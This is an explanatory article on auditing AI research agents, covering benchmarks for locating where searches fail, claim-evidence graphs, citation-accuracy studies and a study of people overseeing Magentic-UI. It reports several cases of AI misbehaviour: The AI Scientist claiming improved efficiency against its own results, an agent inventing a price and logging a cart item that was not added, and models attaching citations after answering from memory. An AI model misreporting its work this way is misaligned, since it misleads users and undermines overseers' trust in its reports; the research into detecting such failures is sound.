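Grok's interface showed no planning steps, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't score it for intent errors or propagation errors. Its missing scores don't mean that it avoided those errors. They could study chains of errors in only three of the six systems, because the others showed too few plans or intermediate summaries. A company could therefore make some of its agent's failures impossible to measure by showing less of each run.

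Differences in what products show also make their scores harder to compare. If a product displays few intermediate summaries, most of its audited claims come from the final report, where misattribution is easier to detect because claims have citations. If a product leaves a page out of its list of sources, a claim based on that page may look fabricated.

Zhan and colleagues describe the reconstructed runs as proxies for the process that providers expose. Some of the text in these runs may be a summary, like the thinking summaries that Google offers developers. If Gemini's web version also shows summaries, the auditor could blame the agent for a mistake introduced during summarizing.

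Even a complete log wouldn't explain why the model made an error, and Zhan and colleagues say their method can't identify causes inside the model. In the invented run, the auditor can tell that no retrieved page mentioned a sawmill closure, but not whether the model reproduced a real closure from its training data, confused Oregon with another state, or wrote a plausible reason for rising unemployment.

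## SearchAuditBench: can AI auditors find where a search went wrong?

Zhan and colleagues used a language model to find the earliest error behind each wrong answer. SearchAuditBench, a benchmark from August 2026, measures how often language models get this right. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built the benchmark from 1,243 failed runs by search agents, marking the decision where each run went wrong. It then tested whether AI auditors could find that decision, explain the mistake and say how to correct it.

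### What each case contains

The runs come from eight open-weight models, including Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2, answering questions from five benchmarks of difficult web searches. Each agent had one tool for searching and one for visiting pages. The average run has 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. About three quarters of that text is tool output, and most of the rest is the model's reasoning.

An annotator marked the critical step in each run, which is the earliest decision that established the failure. Correcting it would have made the right answer reachable again. Neighbouring decisions are sometimes equally defensible choices for the critical step, so the annotator also marked a tolerance span, averaging 4.3 messages. The annotator then chose one of six root causes, wrote a repair, and listed three to five requirements that any good repair should meet.

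One question in the benchmark asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. There is no such number, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. The agent answered 1729, which equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ but isn't a cube. The agent had noted this in its first message, but at message 24 it reasoned that quizzes often misuse the phrase "cube number" and that 1729 was probably the expected answer. The annotator marked message 24 as the critical step and labelled the root cause "constraint neglect", because the agent had relaxed an explicit requirement.

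### The cost of reading a run

A person who read an average run from start to finish would need most of a morning. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, analyzed 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At a rough 0.75 words per token, the time is

$$\frac{65{,}100 \times 0.75}{238} \approx 205 \text{ minutes},$$

or about three hours and 25 minutes. A few very long runs raise the average. The median run would take about two hours, but one run in ten would take eight hours or more. These figures are only approximate, since some of the text is in Chinese and web pages contain many links that nobody reads word for word.

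Annotators skim, so they take less time than this. In *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of errors in general and coding agents, they spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run. *MAADBench* (2026) also counts four further rounds of checking and puts the total for *TRAIL* at about 115 minutes of human work per run. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven experts checked errors that language models had proposed in 2,790 runs. Each expert spent over 300 hours, so together they spent an average of at least 45 minutes per run.

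Liang and colleagues' annotators also had help from Claude Opus 4.6, which first suggested where the error might be. The annotators then checked, moved or rejected its suggestions. Few users would put this much work into checking one answer. By comparison, Liang and colleagues' AI auditor took about three and a half minutes per run with GPT-5.5.

### Three audits and an adjudicator

That auditor, SearchAuditor, receives the question, the agent's wrong answer and the full run. It is told that the run failed, but it doesn't receive the right answer and can't search the web. It starts with three separate audits, which use the same language model with different instructions:

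- The holistic audit reads the run without a prescribed method.
- The backward audit splits the question into requirements and checks the answer against each one. If the run doesn't support a requirement, the audit traces the problem back to the earliest decision where the agent committed to its answer or search direction without checking.
- The forward audit sketches what a competent search would have to do. It then goes through the agent's decisions in order, looking for the first one that set the search on the wrong path.

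In the cube example, the backward audit should list "must be a cube" as a requirement, find that 1729 doesn't meet it, and work back to message 24. The forward audit should reach the same message.

Next, an adjudicator reads the three reports and the full run. An ordinary program also gives it an outline that lists every decision with a short preview of its text, and copies of the original messages around the final answer and each step that an audit proposed. One report may be right when the other two are wrong, so the adjudicator doesn't decide by majority vote. It must cite messages to justify its decision and prefer the earliest step that the evidence supports, which counters a tendency to blame a later message where the agent repeats its mistake more obviously.

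A final model call writes the repair as two to four instructions. Its input includes the diagnosis and evidence windows but not the full run. The instructions may name a wrong candidate for the agent to reject, but they may not name an answer presumed to be right.

### Scores on the benchmark

Liang and colleagues compared SearchAuditor with four other methods. Three come from earlier work on finding errors in agents' runs. The first asks for a diagnosis in a single prompt, the second reads the run step by step until it finds a decisive error, and the third repeatedly halves the run to narrow down the error's location. The fourth, AgentRx, generates rules and checks the run for violations. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5.

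| Method | Exact critical step | Sound diagnosis | Good repair, given a sound diagnosis | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 38.3% | 32.9% | 80.7% | 26.6% |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 27.0% | 79.5% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 39.0% | 29.4% | 83.3% | 24.5% |
| AgentRx | 36.9% | 32.7% | 54.2% | 17.7% |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 38.1% | 84.8% | 32.3% |

A diagnosis is sound if the auditor names a step within the tolerance span and the right root cause. A full pass also requires a repair that meets every requirement the annotator wrote. Liang and colleagues graded repairs only after a sound diagnosis, so the full-pass rate is a product:

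$$\text{full pass} = P(\text{sound diagnosis}) \times P(\text{good repair} \mid \text{sound diagnosis}) = 0.3805 \times 0.8478 \approx 0.323$$

SearchAuditor diagnosed 473 of the 1,243 runs correctly and wrote a good repair for 401 of those. Diagnosis is the main bottleneck, because even a good repair for every correctly diagnosed run would raise the full-pass rate only to 38.1%.

The repair figures are probably a little too high. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the repairs, and a person checked 200 of its verdicts. The person rejected 14% of the repairs the model had passed and accepted 21% of those it had failed. If those rates apply to SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5, the true share of good repairs is about 76%, and the full-pass rate is about 29%. The same correction would lower the single prompt's rate to about 24%, so SearchAuditor would keep most of its lead.

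The step-by-step method was the worst at finding the critical step. It stops at the first step that looks critical, so it judges that step without seeing the later ones, much as someone following a run live would. Some mistakes may be recognizable only from what the agent does later.

SearchAuditor's full-pass rate was lower with other models, at 24.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 18.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

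### Whether a structured view helps

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the outline and evidence windows helped. On a random sample of 300 runs, removing both from the adjudicator's input lowered its accuracy on the exact step by 4.3 points, from 49.0% to 44.7%, and the full-pass rate by 4.7 points. The adjudicator still had the full run, so it lost no information about what the agent had done. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether presenting the same log better helps an auditor.

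The evidence is weak, though, because the 4.3-point difference amounts to only 13 runs. If the two versions had succeeded independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. The true standard error is probably smaller, since both versions worked on the same runs. But another comparison also suggests a fair amount of noise. Replacing the forward audit with a second holistic one gave a full-pass rate of 24.7%, while replacing both specialized audits gave 27.3%. It is hard to see why replacing both should lower the rate less than replacing one.

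The experiment may also have underestimated the effect, because the backward and forward audits kept the outline and the adjudicator still benefited from it through those audits' reports.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that agents should record more of their own plans. The program builds the outline and windows from the ordinary log after the run, so they contain nothing the agent wrote for an overseer. The reader was an AI model, and a person might benefit more or less from the same aids.

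Leaving information out of the log seems to matter much more. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and a coding agent. An AI auditor found the decisive step in 30% of them when it had the full record, and in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the system's configuration.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a log an auditor needs. Zhu and Pu built simple artificial workflows in which an agent had to update the right record in a database. In some, they planted a wrong choice at an early step, and the choice took effect only later. With the full log, the best auditors named the planted step in 97% of the faulty runs. Without the field that showed what the agent had chosen, all five auditors scored zero. The faulty runs came in pairs that looked identical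 without this field, so no auditor could expect to get more than half of them right. The auditors scored below half because they nearly always blamed the later step where the wrong choice took effect.

Four of the five auditors did as well or better when Zhu and Pu hid the tools' inputs and results. These workflows are much simpler than web research, where an auditor needs the retrieved pages to check a claim. Still, the experiment suggests that a useful record has to include the agent's choices and that a longer log isn't always more useful.

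### Root causes and the state worth recording

The root causes in SearchAuditBench suggest which choices a search agent could record. The table shows the median position of the critical step, from 0% at the start of the run to 100% at the end. The last column is an inference from the definitions of the root causes, and Liang and colleagues didn't test it.

| Root cause | Share of failures | Position | Typical mistake | Record that might expose it |
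|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | 50% | Settling on a partial match or dropping a viable candidate | Candidate answers, with reasons for dropping them |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | 40% | Never looking for the key evidence | Queries proposed and run |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | 84% | Accepting an answer that breaks a requirement | Requirements checked for each candidate |
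| Unverified source reliance | 16.5% | 59% | Trusting a search snippet without opening the page | Sources opened, and what they contained |
| Entity-relation misbinding | 11.3% | 62% | Attaching a fact to the wrong person, date or role | Each fact linked to its subject and source |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | 100% | Guessing | Evidence for the final answer |

Q+ keeps explicit sets of queries, which are relevant mainly to gaps in search coverage. A list of candidates, with each constraint marked as met, broken or unchecked, would be relevant to the 46% of failures that come from mismanaging candidates or neglecting constraints.

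But an agent that handles candidates badly may also fill in the list badly. In the cube example, it could have marked "must be a cube" as met because it interpreted the phrase loosely. Even then, an auditor would have a specific entry to check, which is easier than searching 43 messages for where the meaning changed.

Liang and colleagues found further evidence that agents often fail to use what they have retrieved. In 25% of the failed runs, the right answer appeared word for word in the text the tools returned, usually at or before the critical step. Some of these matches may be accidental, since an answer could be a common name or a year. But the share was 36% for candidate mismanagement and 12% for search coverage gaps, as one would expect if many of the matches were genuine.

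SearchAuditBench also reports that coverage gaps cause a smaller share of failures in agents that search more, and concludes that more searching moves failures to a later stage "rather than removing them". The data don't show this. Each failed run has exactly one root cause, so the shares add up to 100%. If extra searching prevented some failures caused by coverage gaps and changed nothing else, the shares of the other causes would still rise.

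The ranking of root causes also depends on how they are defined. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failures by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable, and attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp to exploration, which covers errors made before the agent has a reliable search direction. This could include settling on the wrong candidate too early, which Liang and colleagues would call candidate mismanagement. The 78% and 22.8% figures therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to design a record around one study's percentages.

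How a study defines errors also affects when they seem to happen. Liang and colleagues placed 46% of critical steps in the final third of the run, while Zhan and colleagues traced most chains of errors in Gemini's and OpenAI's runs to the first third. An early false claim can start a chain of errors without deciding the final answer.

### Repairing failed runs

After the critical step, the agents made another 16.7 tool calls on average without recovering. To find out whether an audit could have helped, Liang and colleagues ran two agents on LiveBrowseComp, whose questions depend on recent facts. Kimi-K2.6 answered 213 of the 335 questions incorrectly, and Quest-35B, a smaller model specialized for research, answered 300 incorrectly.

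An auditor using GPT-5.5 diagnosed each of these runs. Liang and colleagues then cut the run off at the step the auditor named, added the auditor's suggested repair as a user message, and let the agent continue. They compared this with restarting the agent from the beginning and with giving it a generic hint, at the step SearchAuditor had chosen, to reconsider its approach.

| Intervention | Kimi-K2.6 runs fixed | Quest-35B runs fixed |
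|---|---|---|
| Fresh retry | 20 (9.4%) | 15 (5.0%) |
| Generic hint | 12 (5.6%) | 14 (4.7%) |
| Single-prompt repair | 9 (4.2%) | 11 (3.7%) |
| AgentRx repair | 13 (6.1%) | 16 (5.3%) |
| SearchAuditor repair | 37 (17.4%) | 31 (10.3%) |

SearchAuditor's repairs fixed about twice as many runs as a fresh retry did, and for both agents the gap is probably too large to be chance. The repairs raised Kimi-K2.6's overall accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%. This is good evidence that auditing a run can lead to a better answer.

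Knowing where the error happened wasn't enough. The generic hint used the step SearchAuditor chose, but it fixed only a third as many of Kimi-K2.6's runs as the full repair and did worse than starting again. Liang and colleagues suggest that an agent resuming a failed run is still influenced by its earlier reasoning, and that starting again avoids this.

The single-prompt auditor's full-pass rate on the benchmark was over four fifths of SearchAuditor's, but its repairs fixed only a quarter as many of Kimi-K2.6's runs, so the benchmark score was a poor guide to how many runs the repairs would fix. SearchAuditor's repairs may have worked better because its repair writer, which is instructed to give concrete search terms and sources, gave more usable advice. Giving that writer the single-prompt auditor's diagnoses would show how much of the difference comes from the advice.

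The experiment also relied on the right answers, which an overseer wouldn't have. Liang and colleagues used them to identify the runs that had failed, and repaired only those. In practice, someone would have to choose which runs to repair, and a repair could spoil a correct answer. Repairing every run would have erased the entire gain if it had spoiled 37 of Kimi-K2.6's 114 correct answers.

### What the benchmark leaves out

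The cases in SearchAuditBench are easier to audit than a random selection of failures would be. The annotators discarded 431 of the 1,674 runs marked as wrong. Some had acceptable answers or flawed questions. In others, the log was incomplete, the decisive evidence never appeared, or several errors were equally to blame. Liang and colleagues don't say how many fell into each group. In the worst case, where all 431 were real failures that SearchAuditor would have missed, its full-pass rate would be 24%.

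The labels are also uncertain, because only one person annotated each case. Chen and colleagues had several experts label their runs independently, and agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about which step caused a failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that benchmarks with one official answer underrate AI auditors, since a reasonable diagnosis can count as wrong. The tolerance spans in SearchAuditBench reduce this problem only when the alternative step is close to the labelled one.

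A different bias could make AI auditors look better. The annotators started from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, so the labels may favour errors that language models tend to detect. Liang and colleagues also did not test people on the same task, so it is unclear whether a person given a few hours would beat 44.9%.

The most important restriction for commercial products is that all eight models show their reasoning. Liang and colleagues excluded models that hide it and left them for future work. In the cube example, the agent's tool call at message 24 was an ordinary search for the phrases "cube number", "sum of two cubes" and "two ways". The decision to relax the requirement appears only in the reasoning. Without the reasoning, an auditor could still see that 1729 isn't a cube, but would have little reason to choose message 24 over the other searches.

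### Auditing without knowing the outcome

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, TELBench, is closer to real oversight in that the auditor isn't told whether the run failed. It draws on 2,790 runs by two open-source research agents, each using three language models on 465 tasks. Wang and colleagues divided each run into spans, stretches of work with a single goal, such as checking one source. Experts marked a span as an error if the agent committed to a mistaken or unsupported claim there and the claim affected its path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected didn't count. TELBench contains 1,000 of these runs, with 12 spans each on average.

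Some runs contained errors but still ended in a correct answer. At least one harmful span appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones, which implies that about a quarter of the runs with an error succeeded. In one example, a helper agent reported that a historian had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad, although the log contained no search to support this. The main agent repeated the claim as verified and then gave the right answer, so a user who checked only the answer would have missed the error.

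Wang and colleagues also built an auditor, DRIFT, which follows claims through a run. First, it lists the claims that matter and notes where each one appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later spans use it. Then it checks whether the evidence in the run supports each claim. Finally, it marks the spans where the agent commits to an unsupported claim or builds on it. In the lighthouse example, the list would include "Edwin Carle designed the lighthouse". The second step should find that the page describes two architects, and the third should trace the error forward to the answer "Wenbury".

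Wang and colleagues scored auditors with F1, which combines the share of flagged spans that were errors with the share of errors that the auditor flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.9 out of 100 when asked to read the whole run once, and 54.9 with DRIFT. Even with DRIFT, it identified the first error in only 24.1% of runs, and in 12.0% of the harder ones.

That is well below the 44.9% that SearchAuditor achieved, even though an auditor has far fewer places to choose from in a TELBench run. SearchAuditor may have done better partly because it was told that the answer was wrong, which gave it a definite mistake to trace back. But the two studies used different models and definitions of an error, so we can't tell from them how much this information helped.

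TELBench doesn't measure false alarms on clean runs either. According to the code page for NJU-LINK's *DRIFT*, the auditor receives only the question and the text of the spans, and it may answer that there is no error. But Wang and colleagues selected only runs with errors, although their corpus also had 900 without any. Zhu and Pu's results suggest this omission is serious. They told auditors to decline when it was impossible to tell from the log where a fault began, but on the more detailed of these logs, two of the five models named a step every time instead of declining.

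Most of DRIFT's improvement came from its list of claims, which it compiles from the finished run. Like SearchAuditor's outline, the list doesn't require the agent to keep a structured record. A designer who wants to help AI auditors could therefore start by organizing the existing log, before asking the agent to write anything extra. But organizing the log can't recover a decision the agent never wrote down, and neither study compared auditors on runs with and without declared plans.

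## Linking each claim to its evidence

DRIFT compiles its list of claims after the agent has finished. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) want research agents to build a similar record while they work, linking every key claim in a report to the passages that support or contradict it. They call this claim-level auditability.

One criticism of ordinary logs is that they record what an agent did but not how its evidence bears on its conclusions. The main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, it was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet the system still reported improved efficiency in its paper. Outside evaluators spent hours tracing the contradiction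 through code and logs.

The evaluators did find the error, so the logs contained enough information. The objection is about how much effort it took to find. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. Their examples compare checking a claim with doing the research by hand. That is more sensible than the literal comparison with the agent's own effort, which would set a very demanding standard for an agent that writes a report in ten minutes.

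### From W3C PROV to a graph of claims

The proposal builds on W3C PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 standard for recording where information came from. PROV describes entities, such as a web page or a report; activities, such as a search; and agents, the people or programs responsible. Its relations record which activity used or produced which entity. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) gives examples of what such records can show, including which model version drafted a passage and which person approved it.

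A PROV record can show that an agent used a page when it wrote a report. But PROV's basic relations don't distinguish a page that supports the report from one that contradicts it. Rasheed and colleagues add this distinction in a graph with three kinds of node. A source node holds an excerpt, its address and the time of retrieval. A reasoning node holds an inference and the name of the model that made it, and a claim node holds a statement and its place in the report. Each edge is labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and a "supports" edge also has a strength from 0 to 1. Anyone who follows the edges backwards from a claim should reach all the evidence that bears on it.

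Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of auditability. The first three are

$$PCov = \frac{|C_{\text{traced}}|}{|C|}, \qquad PSnd = \frac{|P_{\text{supported}}|}{|P|}, \qquad CTran = \frac{|D|}{|K|}.$$

Provenance coverage ($PCov$) is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources. Provenance soundness ($PSnd$) is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a threshold. Contradiction transparency ($CTran$) is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim with the graph and sources available.

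### One claim with evidence on both sides

Suppose the labor-market report claims that unemployment in Oregon fell between January and June. The report cites only the newspaper article, which shows the unadjusted rate falling from 5.4% to 4.9%. The agent also opened a state agency's table, which shows the seasonally adjusted rate rising from 4.8% to 5.0%. These figures are invented.

| Step | Action log | Claim graph |
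|---|---|---|
| 7 | Opened the newspaper article and stored its text | Source: "fell from 5.4% to 4.9%", which supports the claim |
| 9 | Opened the agency's table and stored its text | Source: "adjusted rate rose from 4.8% to 5.0%", which contradicts the claim |
| 14 | Wrote the report | Claim: "Unemployment in Oregon fell between January and June" |

A reader of the log can find the conflict only by opening the result of step 9 and recognizing why it matters. With the graph, the reader can list every claim that has a contradicting source and compare the two excerpts. They would probably then notice the word "adjusted" and correct the sentence.

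The claim has full coverage and its one citation is sound, so only the zero for contradiction transparency reveals a problem. If the agent cites the table as contrary evidence, transparency rises to 1 but soundness falls to 1/2, because the formula counts every cited source and the table doesn't support the claim. Counting only the citations offered as support would fix this. The paper's example has a different problem. A badly documented answer gets a soundness of 0.25, which is explained in the figure as one valid citation out of four, but in the text as one claim out of four with a complete path. The answer has only three claims, and complete paths count toward coverage rather than soundness.

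A more serious difficulty is that something has to recognize the contradiction. If the agent draws the edges itself, they are declared state, even though a program stores them. An agent that had noticed the contradiction would probably have written a different sentence. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want separate checks that run during writing and block unverified claims.

A program can apply some rules without a model's judgement. For example, *NovaFabric* (2026) flags a claim as ungrounded if no tool evidence precedes it. The Oregon claim would pass because the agent had read two relevant pages.

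Contradiction transparency also covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never opened the table would have no conflict to report. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) suggests that models underuse opposing sources. In its experiment, GPT-5.1 supplied citations at points where human authors had cited other work. The sample was balanced so that a third of the human citations were contrasting, but only about 10% of the model's were, even with live web search.

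### How often citations fail

Several audits show that a reader can't assume a cited page supports the claim next to it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested public search and research products with 303 questions. There were 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

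The researchers split each answer into statements and built two matrices, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The citation matrix $M$ has a 1 where the statement cites the source. The factual-support matrix $F$ has a 1 where a language model judged that the source supports the statement. Comparing them gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} F_{ij}}.$$

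If four of an answer's seven citations are correct, and ten correct citations were possible from its sources, its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. The table lists all eight measures and the range for each across the deep-research modes of GPT-5, You.com, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini in August 2025.

| Measure | What it counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers that lack points for one side | 54.7–94.8% |
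| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in a very confident tone | 0–19.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 12.4–87.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0–66.3% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5–97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the statements | 5.5–87.5% |
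| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 50.3–79.1% |
| Citation thoroughness | Possible correct citations that the text includes | 9.1–87.5% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as 40 to 80%. The lower end is uncertain because Gemini's score is 50.3% in their results table but 40.3% in their discussion. GPT-5's figures also look odd, since it scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures and its share of unsupported statements is the remaining 12.5%. The model that judged support correlated only moderately with human annotators (0.62 on 100 checks). These problems make the exact rankings doubtful, but they probably don't account for all the failures.

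The factual-support matrix links claims to evidence, and the researchers built it without the agents' help. It has no separate value for contradiction, so a page that contradicts a statement gets the same 0 as a page on another subject. In the Oregon example, the matrix would mark the article as support but would not show that the table matters.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a check of whether the page supported the claim. A citation also failed if the page didn't mention the claim, so the claim wasn't necessarily false.

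Support fell as the agents did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect information overload. Their method of matching claims to citations may also contribute to the drop, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer research produces longer passages between citations, the method will match more sentences to citations that belong only to a later sentence. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and may do better.

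The best argument for recording links during the run comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which traced where links get lost in three open-source systems whose AI agents pass notes to one another. In the best of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them. The agent that wrote the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors, and about 70% of its errors were citation mistakes rather than unsupported claims. For example, it might use a fact from its notes but drop the citation. DeepHalluBench checks for misattribution in finished runs, but a system that kept the links would prevent some of these errors.

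### Citations added after the fact

A model can cite a page that supports a claim but played no part in producing it. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from memory, then look through the retrieved documents for one that agrees and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) uses this example to distinguish correct citations, where the document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the document also had a causal influence on it. The reader sees the same answer and citation whether or not the citation is faithful.

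Wallat and colleagues tested for after-the-fact citation by copying a few words from a model's answer into another document and asking the question again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model with better controls, and the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on questions about Wikipedia articles. Three agents trained by reinforcement learning to search did no better than the model they were built from. But a model that cites the altered document may just be following the instruction to use the documents provided, as Khan and Bhuyan concede, because that document now contains words from the answer.

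The best experiment changes a fact in the retrieved passages to see whether the model's answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model had first answered 1982 and the passages now gave 1957, an answer of 1957 would show that it relied on the passages, while 1982 would suggest that it relied on memory.

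Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as they did for claims from the passages, so a citation did not show that the model had used the source.

These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For a model with seven billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may read an absurd date and reject it, which the test counts as answering from memory. *Project Ariadne* similarly counted the rejection of a false premise against its agent. The smaller changes are therefore the better guide to how often a model answers from memory. The largest model often noticed the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, it reported the false value, gave the one it remembered and objected to the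 source.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic support checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. They attribute this to models answering from memory and picking a citation that agrees. That doesn't explain this result, because no passage contained the remembered date after the edit, so a competent checker should have detected the mismatch. The result mainly shows that this checker was bad at detecting changed numbers. Their explanation is still a good reason to expect support checks to fail on ordinary answers.

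The models in these experiments were small and received fixed passages. A research agent chooses its own pages, so its memory can also influence what it reads. If it searches for a name it guessed from memory and copies details from the page it finds, editing that page would change the answer, so the test would count the answer as coming from the page. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents often base queries on their own ideas, so a low rate of reliance on memory with fixed passages may understate memory's influence on real research.

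### Whether the origin matters

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true can use a citation the agent found after it had settled on the claim. If the state agency's table gives Oregon's adjusted rate as 5.0%, a report with that number is well supported even if the model had the number before searching. The greater concern is that an agent that already has an answer may cite the page that agrees and ignore the others. Links to contradicting sources would help, provided someone has looked for them.

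Someone judging how the agent works needs more than a correct citation. Suppose a newspaper tests an agent on last year's unemployment figures, finds that every citation is correct, and decides to use it for figures published this morning. If the agent remembered last year's figures and found pages to cite afterwards, the test showed little about whether it can extract a new number from a table.

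Rasheed and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reconstruct "which specific passages influenced which claims", but their soundness measure tests only whether a source supports a claim, not whether it influenced the claim. An agent could write a report from memory, attach matching sources afterwards, and score perfectly on coverage and soundness. Recording the links during writing makes them more likely to reflect the sources the agent used, but confirming this requires an intervention, such as editing a source and running the agent again.

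### Whether the links reduce the work of checking

Rasheed and colleagues report no user study or measured checking times, so they haven't shown that their proposal reduces the effort of checking or helps people find more errors. They suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, but this could favor claims that leave out evidence. A claim that cites one source and omits the contrary evidence would look easy to verify because there is so little to count.

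Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes to check a single sentence against the material given to the agent that wrote it. At that rate, checking the 142 statements in GPT-5's average *DeepTRACE* report would take about 24 hours. A graph linking claims to evidence might cut this considerably, but building one for a report with that many statements and the average of about 18 sources would mean comparing roughly 2,600 pairs of statement and source. Rasheed and colleagues argue that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim, but looking up a link takes much less work than deciding whether it should be there.

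Other designs differ on when to build the graph. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that extends its graph as it works, while *LEDGER* (2026) builds one for human reviewers after the run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks the numbers in AI-written papers against experiment logs, without requiring the agents to keep any special record. DRIFT's results suggest that even links added afterwards can help AI auditors.

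*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with people. Its interface splits an AI-written answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then marks the answer's claims that the papers don't support and the papers' claims that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model significantly less when they used PaperTrail, but they relied on the model's text just as much. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the interface, and they were short of time.

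Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the text each participant changed. By this measure, rewriting a paragraph for style would count far more than correcting "fell" to "rose" in the Oregon claim, so the study doesn't show whether the links helped anyone find an error. A direct test would require planting errors in the reports, including some that can be detected only from a source that contradicts them.

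## Magentic-UI: do people catch errors when shown the steps?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies that tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when they can see its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of AI agents.

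Magentic-UI is an agent that controls a web browser, runs code and works with files. It gives short answers instead of long reports and isn't a deep-research product, but most of its tasks in these studies involved gathering information, such as comparing ticket prices or finding gyms near a museum. The participants were better prepared than most users would be. The paper *Magentic-UI* (2025), which seems to describe the first of the three studies, reports that 83% of participants had used a research agent in the past month.

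### Three tasks at once

The first study used Magentic-UI's standard interface, which shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and the final answer. Next to this text, users see the live browser and a series of screenshots. They can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needs their approval before doing anything irreversible.

Each participant had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, save a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Running the tasks together imitates how people might use a slow agent, but it also divides participants' attention.

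The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. These figures count the result after any help from the participant, so they measure the person and the agent together.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

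The error in the pizza task came from a false log entry. After a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Other participants saw a warning sign and ignored it. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

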